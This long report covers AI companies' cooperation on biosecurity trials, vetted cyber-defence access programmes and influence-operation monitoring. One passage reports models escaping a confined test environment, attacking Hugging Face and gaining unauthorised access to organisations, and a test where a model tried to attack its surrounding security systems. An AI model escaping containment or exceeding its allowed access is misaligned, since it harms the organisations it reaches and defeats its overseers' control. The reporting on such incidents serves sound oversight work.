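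Testers can measure hacking ability directly by letting a model attack a real program on an isolated computer and seeing whether it gets in. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold less than four weeks after suspecting it. The equivalent test in biology would be to have somebody build a weapon, which nobody can do as a test, as RAND's Steph Guerra told the Financial Times in an article reprinted by The Irish Times.

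Experts' tests of chatbots don't settle the matter either. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot that described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and offered further steps he hadn't asked for. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to such reports by saying that the models' answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. An expert may well recognise danger in an answer that a novice couldn't use. Relman said in September 2026 that scientists had not reached a consensus on how large the risk is.

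The thresholds had some influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have since added classifiers for biological weapons. The precautions spread further than agreement about the risk did, perhaps because a company needs less evidence to install a filter than to convince a competitor or a legislature.

### What the trials found

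The best evidence on novices comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a real laboratory, working on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless.

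Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but even that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

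The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants with AI also got further through the work, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement.

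In another trial, novices did far better with AI, but on computer-based tasks rather than in a lab. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems. Those who could use several companies' models were about four times as accurate as those who couldn't. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices may have had longer.

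On one of these tests, about failed virology experiments, experts averaged 22% and novices using AI averaged 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who use a model evidently miss much of the knowledge it contains, though that may change as people get more practice.

One explanation for the gap between the two trials is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Newer models may do little to improve people's manual skills, but they probably make fewer mistakes, so the trial's reassuring result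 may already be too optimistic.

There is less evidence about trained people. Anthropic found in 2026 that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its Mythos Preview model than with the internet alone, although its assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. No comparable trial seems to have tested experts in a laboratory, though experts may be the first people to get a dangerous level of help from AI.

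The Active Site trial brought opinions closer together. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's outcome. Their median guess was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

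Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. At first the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the respondents learned the trial's results, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial alone doesn't explain these changes. Still, there was more agreement here than on the thresholds.

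### What the companies have pooled

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Supporting the trial may be the most useful thing the companies have done together on biology, because the trial covered three rivals' models without requiring any of them to share its own test results.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator that took part in the research. Most of that cost doesn't depend on how many models the participants use, so a joint trial is much cheaper than separate ones. METR proposed a trial about every six months, possibly paid for jointly by companies. Two a year would cost each of the Forum's six members about $630,000. METR considers good staff a bigger obstacle than money, which is another reason to build one strong team instead of several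 weak ones.

Joint trials would still take longer than the days or weeks that companies usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's participants were working. METR therefore wants companies to keep using quick tests for each release and to check them against the slower trials. If a trial reveals a danger after release, a company can still tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself.

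The Frontier Model Forum has also worked on common methods. It has published a classification of biology tests by method and subject, and its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts test results into those that companies can publish, those to share with trusted experts, and those to keep private. Companies can use these categories even if they disagree about the risk.

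Frontier Model Forum members did more practical work under the Forum's information-sharing agreement by preparing guidance and test data for dual-use prompts. In February 2026, the Forum promised to describe this material later in the year. Without the details, outsiders can't judge whether the guidance settles hard cases or only lists them.

Common thresholds are a more distant goal, though Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* includes them among its aims. Even a shared trial fits some companies' policies better than others. Active Site compared AI with the internet alone, which is close to the baseline in Google's framework. To test Anthropic's upper threshold, researchers would need a comparison group with AI models from 2023 and participants with much more training.

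### When companies draw the line in different places

A company that takes a different view of research can appear to have weak safeguards when tested on SecureBio's prompts. Suppose it refuses all 249 of the most dangerous prompts but answers all 149 dual-use ones, because it wants to help scientists and can't verify who they are. If every prompt counts equally, it scores 63%. Another company could get the same score with a faulty filter that misses 37% of the most dangerous requests.

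Publishing separate results for each set would distinguish these cases. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that companies report results on shared tests by type of risk, along with how often their models refuse harmless questions. It also recommends reporting separately on each way they offer a model, since a vetted laboratory and an anonymous customer may get different safeguards.

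Companies can therefore pool data without agreeing on what to refuse. They can share prompts and an expert's grade of how dangerous each one is, and each company can decide which grades to refuse. A classifier is harder to share because whoever trained it has already made that decision. A company that wants to attract biologists may find Anthropic's filter unusable, even if it applies Anthropic's standards accurately.

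Which questions a company refuses also depends on whether it can check who is asking. Refusing the public does less harm if real researchers can get access another way. Amodei has suggested building on the rules that drug companies already use for handling dangerous materials. Better vetting might therefore make companies' refusal policies more similar, even if they still disagree about the risk. Until then, someone refused by the strictest developer can ask a more permissive one the same question.

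### What open-weight models do to everyone else's filters

The most permissive option is usually an open-weight model. The best one that SecureBio tested refused fewer than half of the 398 prompts in the first two sets. A different view of dual-use research can't explain this, because even if every refusal had been to one of the 249 most dangerous questions, the model would still have answered about 50 of them. A user can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't take the model back.

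SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability, and concludes that even the best filters offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are freely available. Active Site published its results almost six months after its trial ended. By then, open-weight models as capable as the ones in the trial were probably available.

"Little" may be too strong, because some misusers stay with familiar products. The Irish Times reported that University of Cambridge researchers had found Boko Haram militants using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI, in some cases to design explosives. Filters on the first four can stop or expose some of that use. But the militants were already using several models, so a refusal from one might not have delayed them for long. Filters on closed models mostly delay a determined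 group, and their value depends on what people do with the extra time.

Open weights also benefit research and defence. A laboratory can run a downloaded model on its own computers, keep its data private and adapt the model to its work without waiting for an American company's approval. Stanford researcher Brian Hie used Evo, an openly released AI system for biology, to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. Hie told the New York Times that newer versions could help fight cancer but might also create new toxins. Open models also let independent researchers study safeguards, including how easily someone can remove them.

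This is a good reason not to restrict biological AI in general. It is a weaker defence of models that answer the most dangerous questions, since very few vaccine researchers need those answers and a vetting programme could serve the ones who do. But OpenAI, whose *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues for using AI against disease, decides for itself who gets its specialised biology model. A scientist whose country or institution is left out of such programmes might reasonably prefer a model that nobody can withdraw.

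Some protections work whichever model a person uses. In Olvera's seven-step chain, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. OpenAI has called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more strictly, and in 2026 the United States introduced rules on ordering it. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*.

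In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. OpenAI and Anthropic promised it up to £200 million, largely in credits for their own models, and Google DeepMind agreed to collaborate on research, as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* reports.

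## Cyberattacks: rival programmes for the same defenders

Companies disagree about which biology questions a model should answer partly because they often can't check who is asking. For hacking, Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that does check. Both companies give approved defenders, the people who find and repair weaknesses in software, abilities that they keep from the public. Each programme has its own models and rules, but the two serve many of the same defenders.

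### Why defenders need what attackers want

Large programs almost always contain security flaws that nobody has noticed. Someone who finds one can report it to the program's maintainers, who write a patch for users to install. They can also write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Both uses require finding the flaw first, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

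Defenders need exploits too, so training models never to write them doesn't solve the problem. A maintainer with 200 suspected flaws and time to repair 20 wants to know which ones an attacker could use, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is usable. Companies also pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester's requests to a model can look just like a criminal's, since the model can't see whether the company gave permission.

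Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. According to Quartz (2026), Mythos Preview could also write a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases.

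A flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch, which may be long after the flaw is found. If attackers get a flaw-finding model at the same time as defenders, they can exploit the flaws while repairs are still under way. Both companies' programmes try to give defenders a head start by giving them access first.

### What Project Glasswing offered and asked for

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, and said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The project's 11 outside launch partners included the AI developers Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon (through its cloud business). Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse), also joined. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview.

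Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Credits are cheaper to give than cash, and they introduce customers to a product. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

The competitors joined mostly as owners of software that many people depend on. Google can use Mythos Preview to repair Chrome however it ranks the dangers of biology and hacking, so the project needed much less agreement about threats than a common safety policy would. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. OpenAI does neither on a comparable scale, which may be part of why it wasn't a launch partner, though Anthropic's announcement didn't explain its absence.

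Anthropic asked its partners for little in return. They would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. At first, partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, the partners themselves had wanted this rule, because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and being targeted by attackers if their involvement became known.

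Confidentiality protects whoever finds a flaw but can leave others exposed. If a bank finds a flaw in a program that a hospital also uses, the hospital can't protect itself until somebody tells it. In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code outside the programme if they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) quotes the company as saying it fully supported such sharing.

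Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic the following week that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. He encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. Anthropic had already started changing its rules, though lawmakers and others had been pressing for wider access to the findings.

### More flaws than anyone could repair

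Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (May 22, 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

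Anthropic gave fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security researchers then checked some of these.

| Open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real and as serious as high or critical | 1,094 |

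The model was therefore usually right that there was a flaw (91% of the time) but overestimated the severity of many. If the unchecked flaws were like the checked ones, only about 3,900 of the 6,202 it rated as serious would be, so its figure would exaggerate the number of serious flaws by more than half.

Repairing them went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some that maintainers asked to receive unchecked, and 75 of them (14%) had been patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Part of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic's count also probably missed some patches that nobody announced. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already flooded with poor bug reports written by AI.

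Companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start is most valuable to organisations with the staff to act on it. A second programme that finds more flaws may do little for a volunteer who can't keep up with the first.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many ran or supplied power, water, healthcare and communications systems, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

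Anthropic also started putting more of its support into fixing flaws. In August, it created a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source developers to use on this work, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust those patches.

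### OpenAI's trusted access and the Astra finding

Unlike Anthropic, which began by keeping a model from the public and choosing partners, OpenAI sold its general models with safeguards and relaxed them for people who could show they were defenders. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI verifies applicants and then makes its classifiers block fewer of their requests.

Many defenders had complained that the leading models refused too much legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes some of the filters around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for work like investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained in security, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

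OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits or getting around a login.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol's own training led it to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get one that would comply. But GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short.

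Three days before this launch, OpenAI had announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra. It was therefore tightening restrictions on Astra in the same week that it loosened them for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The two decisions were largely compatible, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, below Critical, and controlled who could use it. OpenAI also responded to Astra's greater ability by restricting access rather than permanently withholding the model from defenders.

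OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, partly on evidence from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

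OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced security abilities from the first testers to Daybreak Blue. It also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. The company expected these safeguards to hinder honest users more than it wanted, at least at first.

Although their safety frameworks treat hacking differently, both companies ended up checking users' identities and giving defenders the strongest abilities first. Each could reach that policy from its own view of the risk.

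### Who gets in, and who decides

The programmes have become more alike. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| | Anthropic, since October 2026 | OpenAI, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red |
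| Who can apply | Individuals for Defense, organisations for all three | Individuals and organisations |
| Highest level covers | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Advanced flaw research and exploit development |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized | OpenAI |
| Conditions | Identity checks, stored data, secure accounts | Identity checks, monitoring, hardware security keys for individuals |

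Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though Red Team decisions have been taking longer. A testing firm applying for Red Team access might show an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company can have up to 75 approved users at the Red Team level and 25 at the highest level. Some uses are forbidden at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

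Both companies make these decisions privately. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. A European bank or power company that wants the Specialized level also depends on a review involving the US government. That may be a reasonable precaution for a model that can attack power grids, but it gives American officials a say in how other countries test their own grids.

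Approval by one company doesn't seem to count with the other, so a defender who wants access to both companies' models has to apply twice. But separate reviews also give honest defenders a second chance at getting access. If each company wrongly rejected 20 of every 100 honest applicants, and their mistakes were independent, only 4 of every 100 who applied to both would be rejected by both (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%).

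Impostors get a second chance too. If each company wrongly approves 5 of every 100 impostors, almost 10 will get into at least one programme (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%). The number would be lower if both companies accepted the same forged papers, because the same impostors would then get into both programmes. The companies could reduce it further by warning each other about impostors they catch, but if one company mistook an honest researcher for an impostor, the other could then reject that researcher too.

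### Whether findings cross between the programmes

Reports of flaws pass between the programmes more easily than applications do, because whoever finds a flaw usually reports it to the software's owner. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8 that together could let an attacker get past one of Chrome's protective barriers. It reported them to Google, a competitor in AI and a Glasswing partner, and Google fixed the problem. OpenAI was able to help a Glasswing partner without joining the programme, and the fix benefits Chrome's users whichever AI they prefer.

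Open-source projects are harder, because several companies may search the same code and send their reports to the same few volunteers. Suppose a project has 100 flaws, and two programmes each find 60 of them independently. Together they find 84, which is a good reason to have more than one programme. But the maintainers receive 120 reports, 36 of them duplicates, and may get two different patches for the same flaw.

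In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to deal with this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA are founding members. Akrites has a shared response team and a single confidential process for reporting flaws, so a maintainer can work with one partner instead of many. If an important program no longer has a maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

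Members contribute engineers, expertise or money. Varun Badhwar, who runs the security firm Endor Labs, one of the founding companies, said fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months had a patch. That is lower than Anthropic's 14%, though Anthropic counted only serious flaws it had already reported.

Through Akrites, Anthropic and OpenAI cooperate at the stage where duplication does the most damage. They can still compete over whose model finds more flaws, and neither has to give the other access to its best model or adopt the other's rules for approving users. The arrangement covers only the flaws the models find, so neither company learns from it who has been trying to misuse the models.

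### The Hugging Face incident and the proposal for SAFE

In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a confined testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. Anthropic later discovered that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

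Nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations, so the attacks weren't misuse. But they showed the companies that a model with strong hacking skills can be dangerous even when only its developer is using it. OpenAI later built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

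On July 27, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share security tools. Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French AI developer Mistral joined, and Amazon followed in August. A week after the launch, some members proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, to collect reports of security incidents involving AI and work out what others could learn from them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems as a model.

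SAFE would cover near misses as well as successful attacks. A company normally patches an ordinary software flaw and publishes a description to warn others. In comments reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), the security specialist Jacob Krell argued that neither step works well when an AI agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have had. He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news.

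The draft is stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement. It would require participants to disclose certain incidents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. These duties would add to any reports required by law.

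A participant would also have to keep good records. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, logs, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a full timeline among the evidence to preserve. SAFE could turn its findings into reusable tests or settings, such as blocking an agent's internet access by default. A company could adopt such a setting without knowing whose agent had escaped.

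The Alliance's obvious weakness is that it didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents. Hugging Face could describe the attack from the victim's side, but only OpenAI could say in detail what its models had been doing beforehand. A developer has good reasons to hesitate to share such details, since it would be admitting failures to competitors and customers, mostly for others' benefit.

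In October, a journalist asked Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, whether members would really share with rivals. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Weatherford said the Alliance's success depended on its participants and acknowledged that some would ask whether sharing was good for their company. He also said hundreds of companies were waiting to join, which is better evidence that membership is attractive than that members will report their failures.

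The Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September, which should make it easier for NVIDIA's competitors to accept. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members on October 9, though the Alliance continued to grow. SAFE was still a request for comments in September and does not seem to have become a working exchange by early December.

### The August letter

On August 27, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. By early September the letter had more than 150 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to TechInformed. It brought together companies that SAFE hadn't.

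It warned that attacks using AI would become much more common within months. It asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and security companies to share threat intelligence and help essential services install defences. It also asked governments to pay to protect hospitals, water utilities and local authorities that can't afford it themselves, and AI developers to provide funding, training and "responsible model access".

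The letter set no deadlines and pledged no money, which probably made it easier to sign. Anthropic could take responsible access to mean a vetted programme, while Hugging Face could take it to include models that anyone can download. Stix and Maas warned about this kind of vague shared principle.

The letter also created no body to follow up on its requests, so by December there was little to measure apart from the signatures. Anthropic expanded its access programme in October, but it had announced that plan in June. Its $35 million fund for open-source repairs also came before the letter. Both are the kind of help the letter asked for, but neither is good evidence that the letter changed what a company did.

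### Restricted access or open tools

Anthropic argues for restricting access to give defenders time. It wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos Preview, and that releasing one without them would soon make attacks much cheaper and easier for almost anyone. Giving the model first to organisations whose software protects the most people lets them repair that software before attackers catch up. OpenAI likewise says the time left to equip trusted defenders is shrinking.

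The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that defenders need tools they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* adds that such defences keep working when a customer changes its model or supplier. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* cites experience with ordinary software, where shared tools and public review improved security. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, says broad access to defensive tools spreads protection much further.

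The argument for openness became stronger in June, when export controls led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 for the partners who had it. Nobody can do that to a model running on a defender's own computer. Restricted programmes also favour organisations that can prove their identity and meet the security conditions, which may be hard for a small water utility.

But the comparison with open-source software has limits. OpenBSD's code was open to inspection for all 27 years that its flaw went unnoticed. A model's weights are only numbers, so people can't read them as they would read a program, and publishing them lets an attacker run the model without anybody watching.

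Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic charges for access to its models, while NVIDIA sells the chips that run other people's models. The Alliance says on its website that when many organisations can build on capable models, competition extends to chips, applications and services.

Many companies support both approaches. At least seven of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners have also joined the Alliance, among them Microsoft, Cisco and NVIDIA itself. When the software company GitLab joined in October, it wrote in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it didn't want to present open and closed models as opposites.

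Much of what the Alliance shares is also fairly safe to publish. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes tools that limit what an agent can reach or record what it did, and these are of little use to an attacker. Cloudflare, Visa and Capital One have released software that is harder to classify. It organises AI agents to search for flaws, and could presumably search a stranger's code as well as its owner's. How dangerous it is depends mostly on the model connected to it.

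The two sides disagree most about whether to release the weights of the strongest models. The answer depends on how long restrictions can keep attackers behind defenders. In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without good safeguards. By that estimate, defenders would lose their head start between December 2026 and June 2027.

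## Influence operations: monitoring a threat that developers rank differently

Developers mostly agree that hacking is dangerous enough to justify restrictions on their strongest models, but they disagree about covert propaganda. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, and Google added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. Yet OpenAI has kept publishing about propagandists since then, and Google's reports on AI misuse are still mostly about hackers. This suggests that companies don't decide what to watch for based on their frameworks.

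An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it. For example, a government might run a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and all praise the same policy.

### How a developer finds an influence operation

Some investigations start with the developer's own monitoring. Anthropic found a man in Bangladesh using a program called "fake_news_3.py", which sent Claude the same request every time for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions of pictures. Other investigations start with outside tips, as when researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

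Investigators then look for related accounts, because banning one achieves little. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. Shared instructions, working hours or web hosting can reveal a network. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency partly because they ran on the same hosting setup. The sites had also published nearly identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of each other.

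An AI developer can see propagandists drafting their posts but not who reads them, and the social network where the posts appear can't see the drafting. Investigators match drafts to published posts by searching the internet for the exact wording. In one Russian case, OpenAI found that six X accounts had posted tweets from a single batch of seven.

Working out who is responsible is often harder. Some users reveal who they are, such as Iranian users who used foreign phone numbers to hide their identity but then told Claude which state institution they worked for. In other cases, the evidence points only to a country. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who promoted a fake think tank supposedly based in Israel. OpenAI couldn't determine how these users were connected to the few real people in Israel who seemed to represent it.

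After banning the accounts, the developer often sends partners the names of fake sites and accounts, and it may publish a report. It runs a real risk of mistaking legal marketing for an influence operation, because marketing agencies also routinely request batches of cheerful posts. One Kenyan operator used the same method to spread political propaganda and to advertise shops.

### The first joint disclosure and the elections accord

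OpenAI's public reporting began in February 2024 with a joint disclosure with Microsoft. The companies named five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models, mostly for modest tasks such as translation, research and fixing code. Each company contributed information the other lacked. Microsoft had tracked the groups through its security business, and OpenAI could see what they asked its models to do.

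But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so the two were partners more than rivals. Microsoft also promised to notify other AI providers when it found such groups using their services, which could help actual competitors.

Two days later, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The signatories promised to work on ways to label and detect such content, respond to it on their services, and share what they learned. The accord covered fake audio, video and images, but not written propaganda, which is most of what chatbots produce for influence operations.

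The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the accord about a year later. It found that many companies had reported relevant work, but unevenly, and that the accord had no way to hold them to their promises. In August 2024, paying users of X, which had signed the accord, could use the Grok chatbot to make realistic fake pictures of the American presidential candidates.

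AI fakes were less common than people had feared. Meta said that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. This doesn't show that the accord worked, since propagandists may have found such fakes less useful than people expected.

### What the companies' threat reports cover

Four large companies now report regularly on misuse of AI.

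| Company | Main reports in 2025 and 2026 | Main subjects | Measure of influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February, June and October 2025; February, June and August 2026 | Propaganda, scams and hacking | Breakout Scale, from 1 to 6 |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | Hacking and fraud, later with much more on propaganda | Breakout Scale |
| Google | January and November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | Mostly hacking | Description, without a score |
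| Microsoft | Once a year | Cybersecurity in general | Count of AI-made items in 2025 |

OpenAI's reports show no sign that it lost interest in influence operations after April 2025. Influence operations took up two of the seven case-study sections in its October 2025 report and four of the seven in February 2026. Its June and August 2026 reports covered nothing else. Published cases are a poor measure of effort, but OpenAI would presumably have run out of new cases if it had stopped looking for them.

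Google's reports put less emphasis on influence operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) highlighted malware that uses AI while it runs, and the November 16, 2026 issue has "Agentic Threat Activity" in its subtitle. In May 2026, the group described propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia who used AI for research, writing and translation. It had not found the resulting content in circulation and saw no breakthrough in the propagandists' capabilities.

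Google may care more about propaganda than these reports suggest, since it has listed the YouTube channels it removes for influence operations in a separate bulletin. Its framework and its threat reports also address different problems. The framework's manipulation threshold concerns models persuasive enough to cause severe harm, which a company looks for through testing, while the threat reports concern people who misuse existing models, whom a company finds by monitoring accounts.

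Developers can catch propagandists by monitoring accounts, but they can't use that monitoring to learn how persuasive a new model is before release. If the change in OpenAI's framework left a gap, it is probably in measuring persuasiveness before release.

Anthropic's August 2025 report led with extortion, North Korean job fraud and ransomware, but its September 2026 report covered nine influence operations. Microsoft (2025) gave state propaganda its own section, but none of the ten main takeaways in Microsoft (2026) is about influence operations.

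Commercial interests may affect which cases get attention. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts from China. One blamed AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and seemed to belong to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked users' data. OpenAI found almost no public response to either group but considered them significant because of what they targeted. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an obvious interest in publicising a foreign campaign against them, though it acknowledged that the debate over energy prices was legitimate.

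### How much the operations achieve

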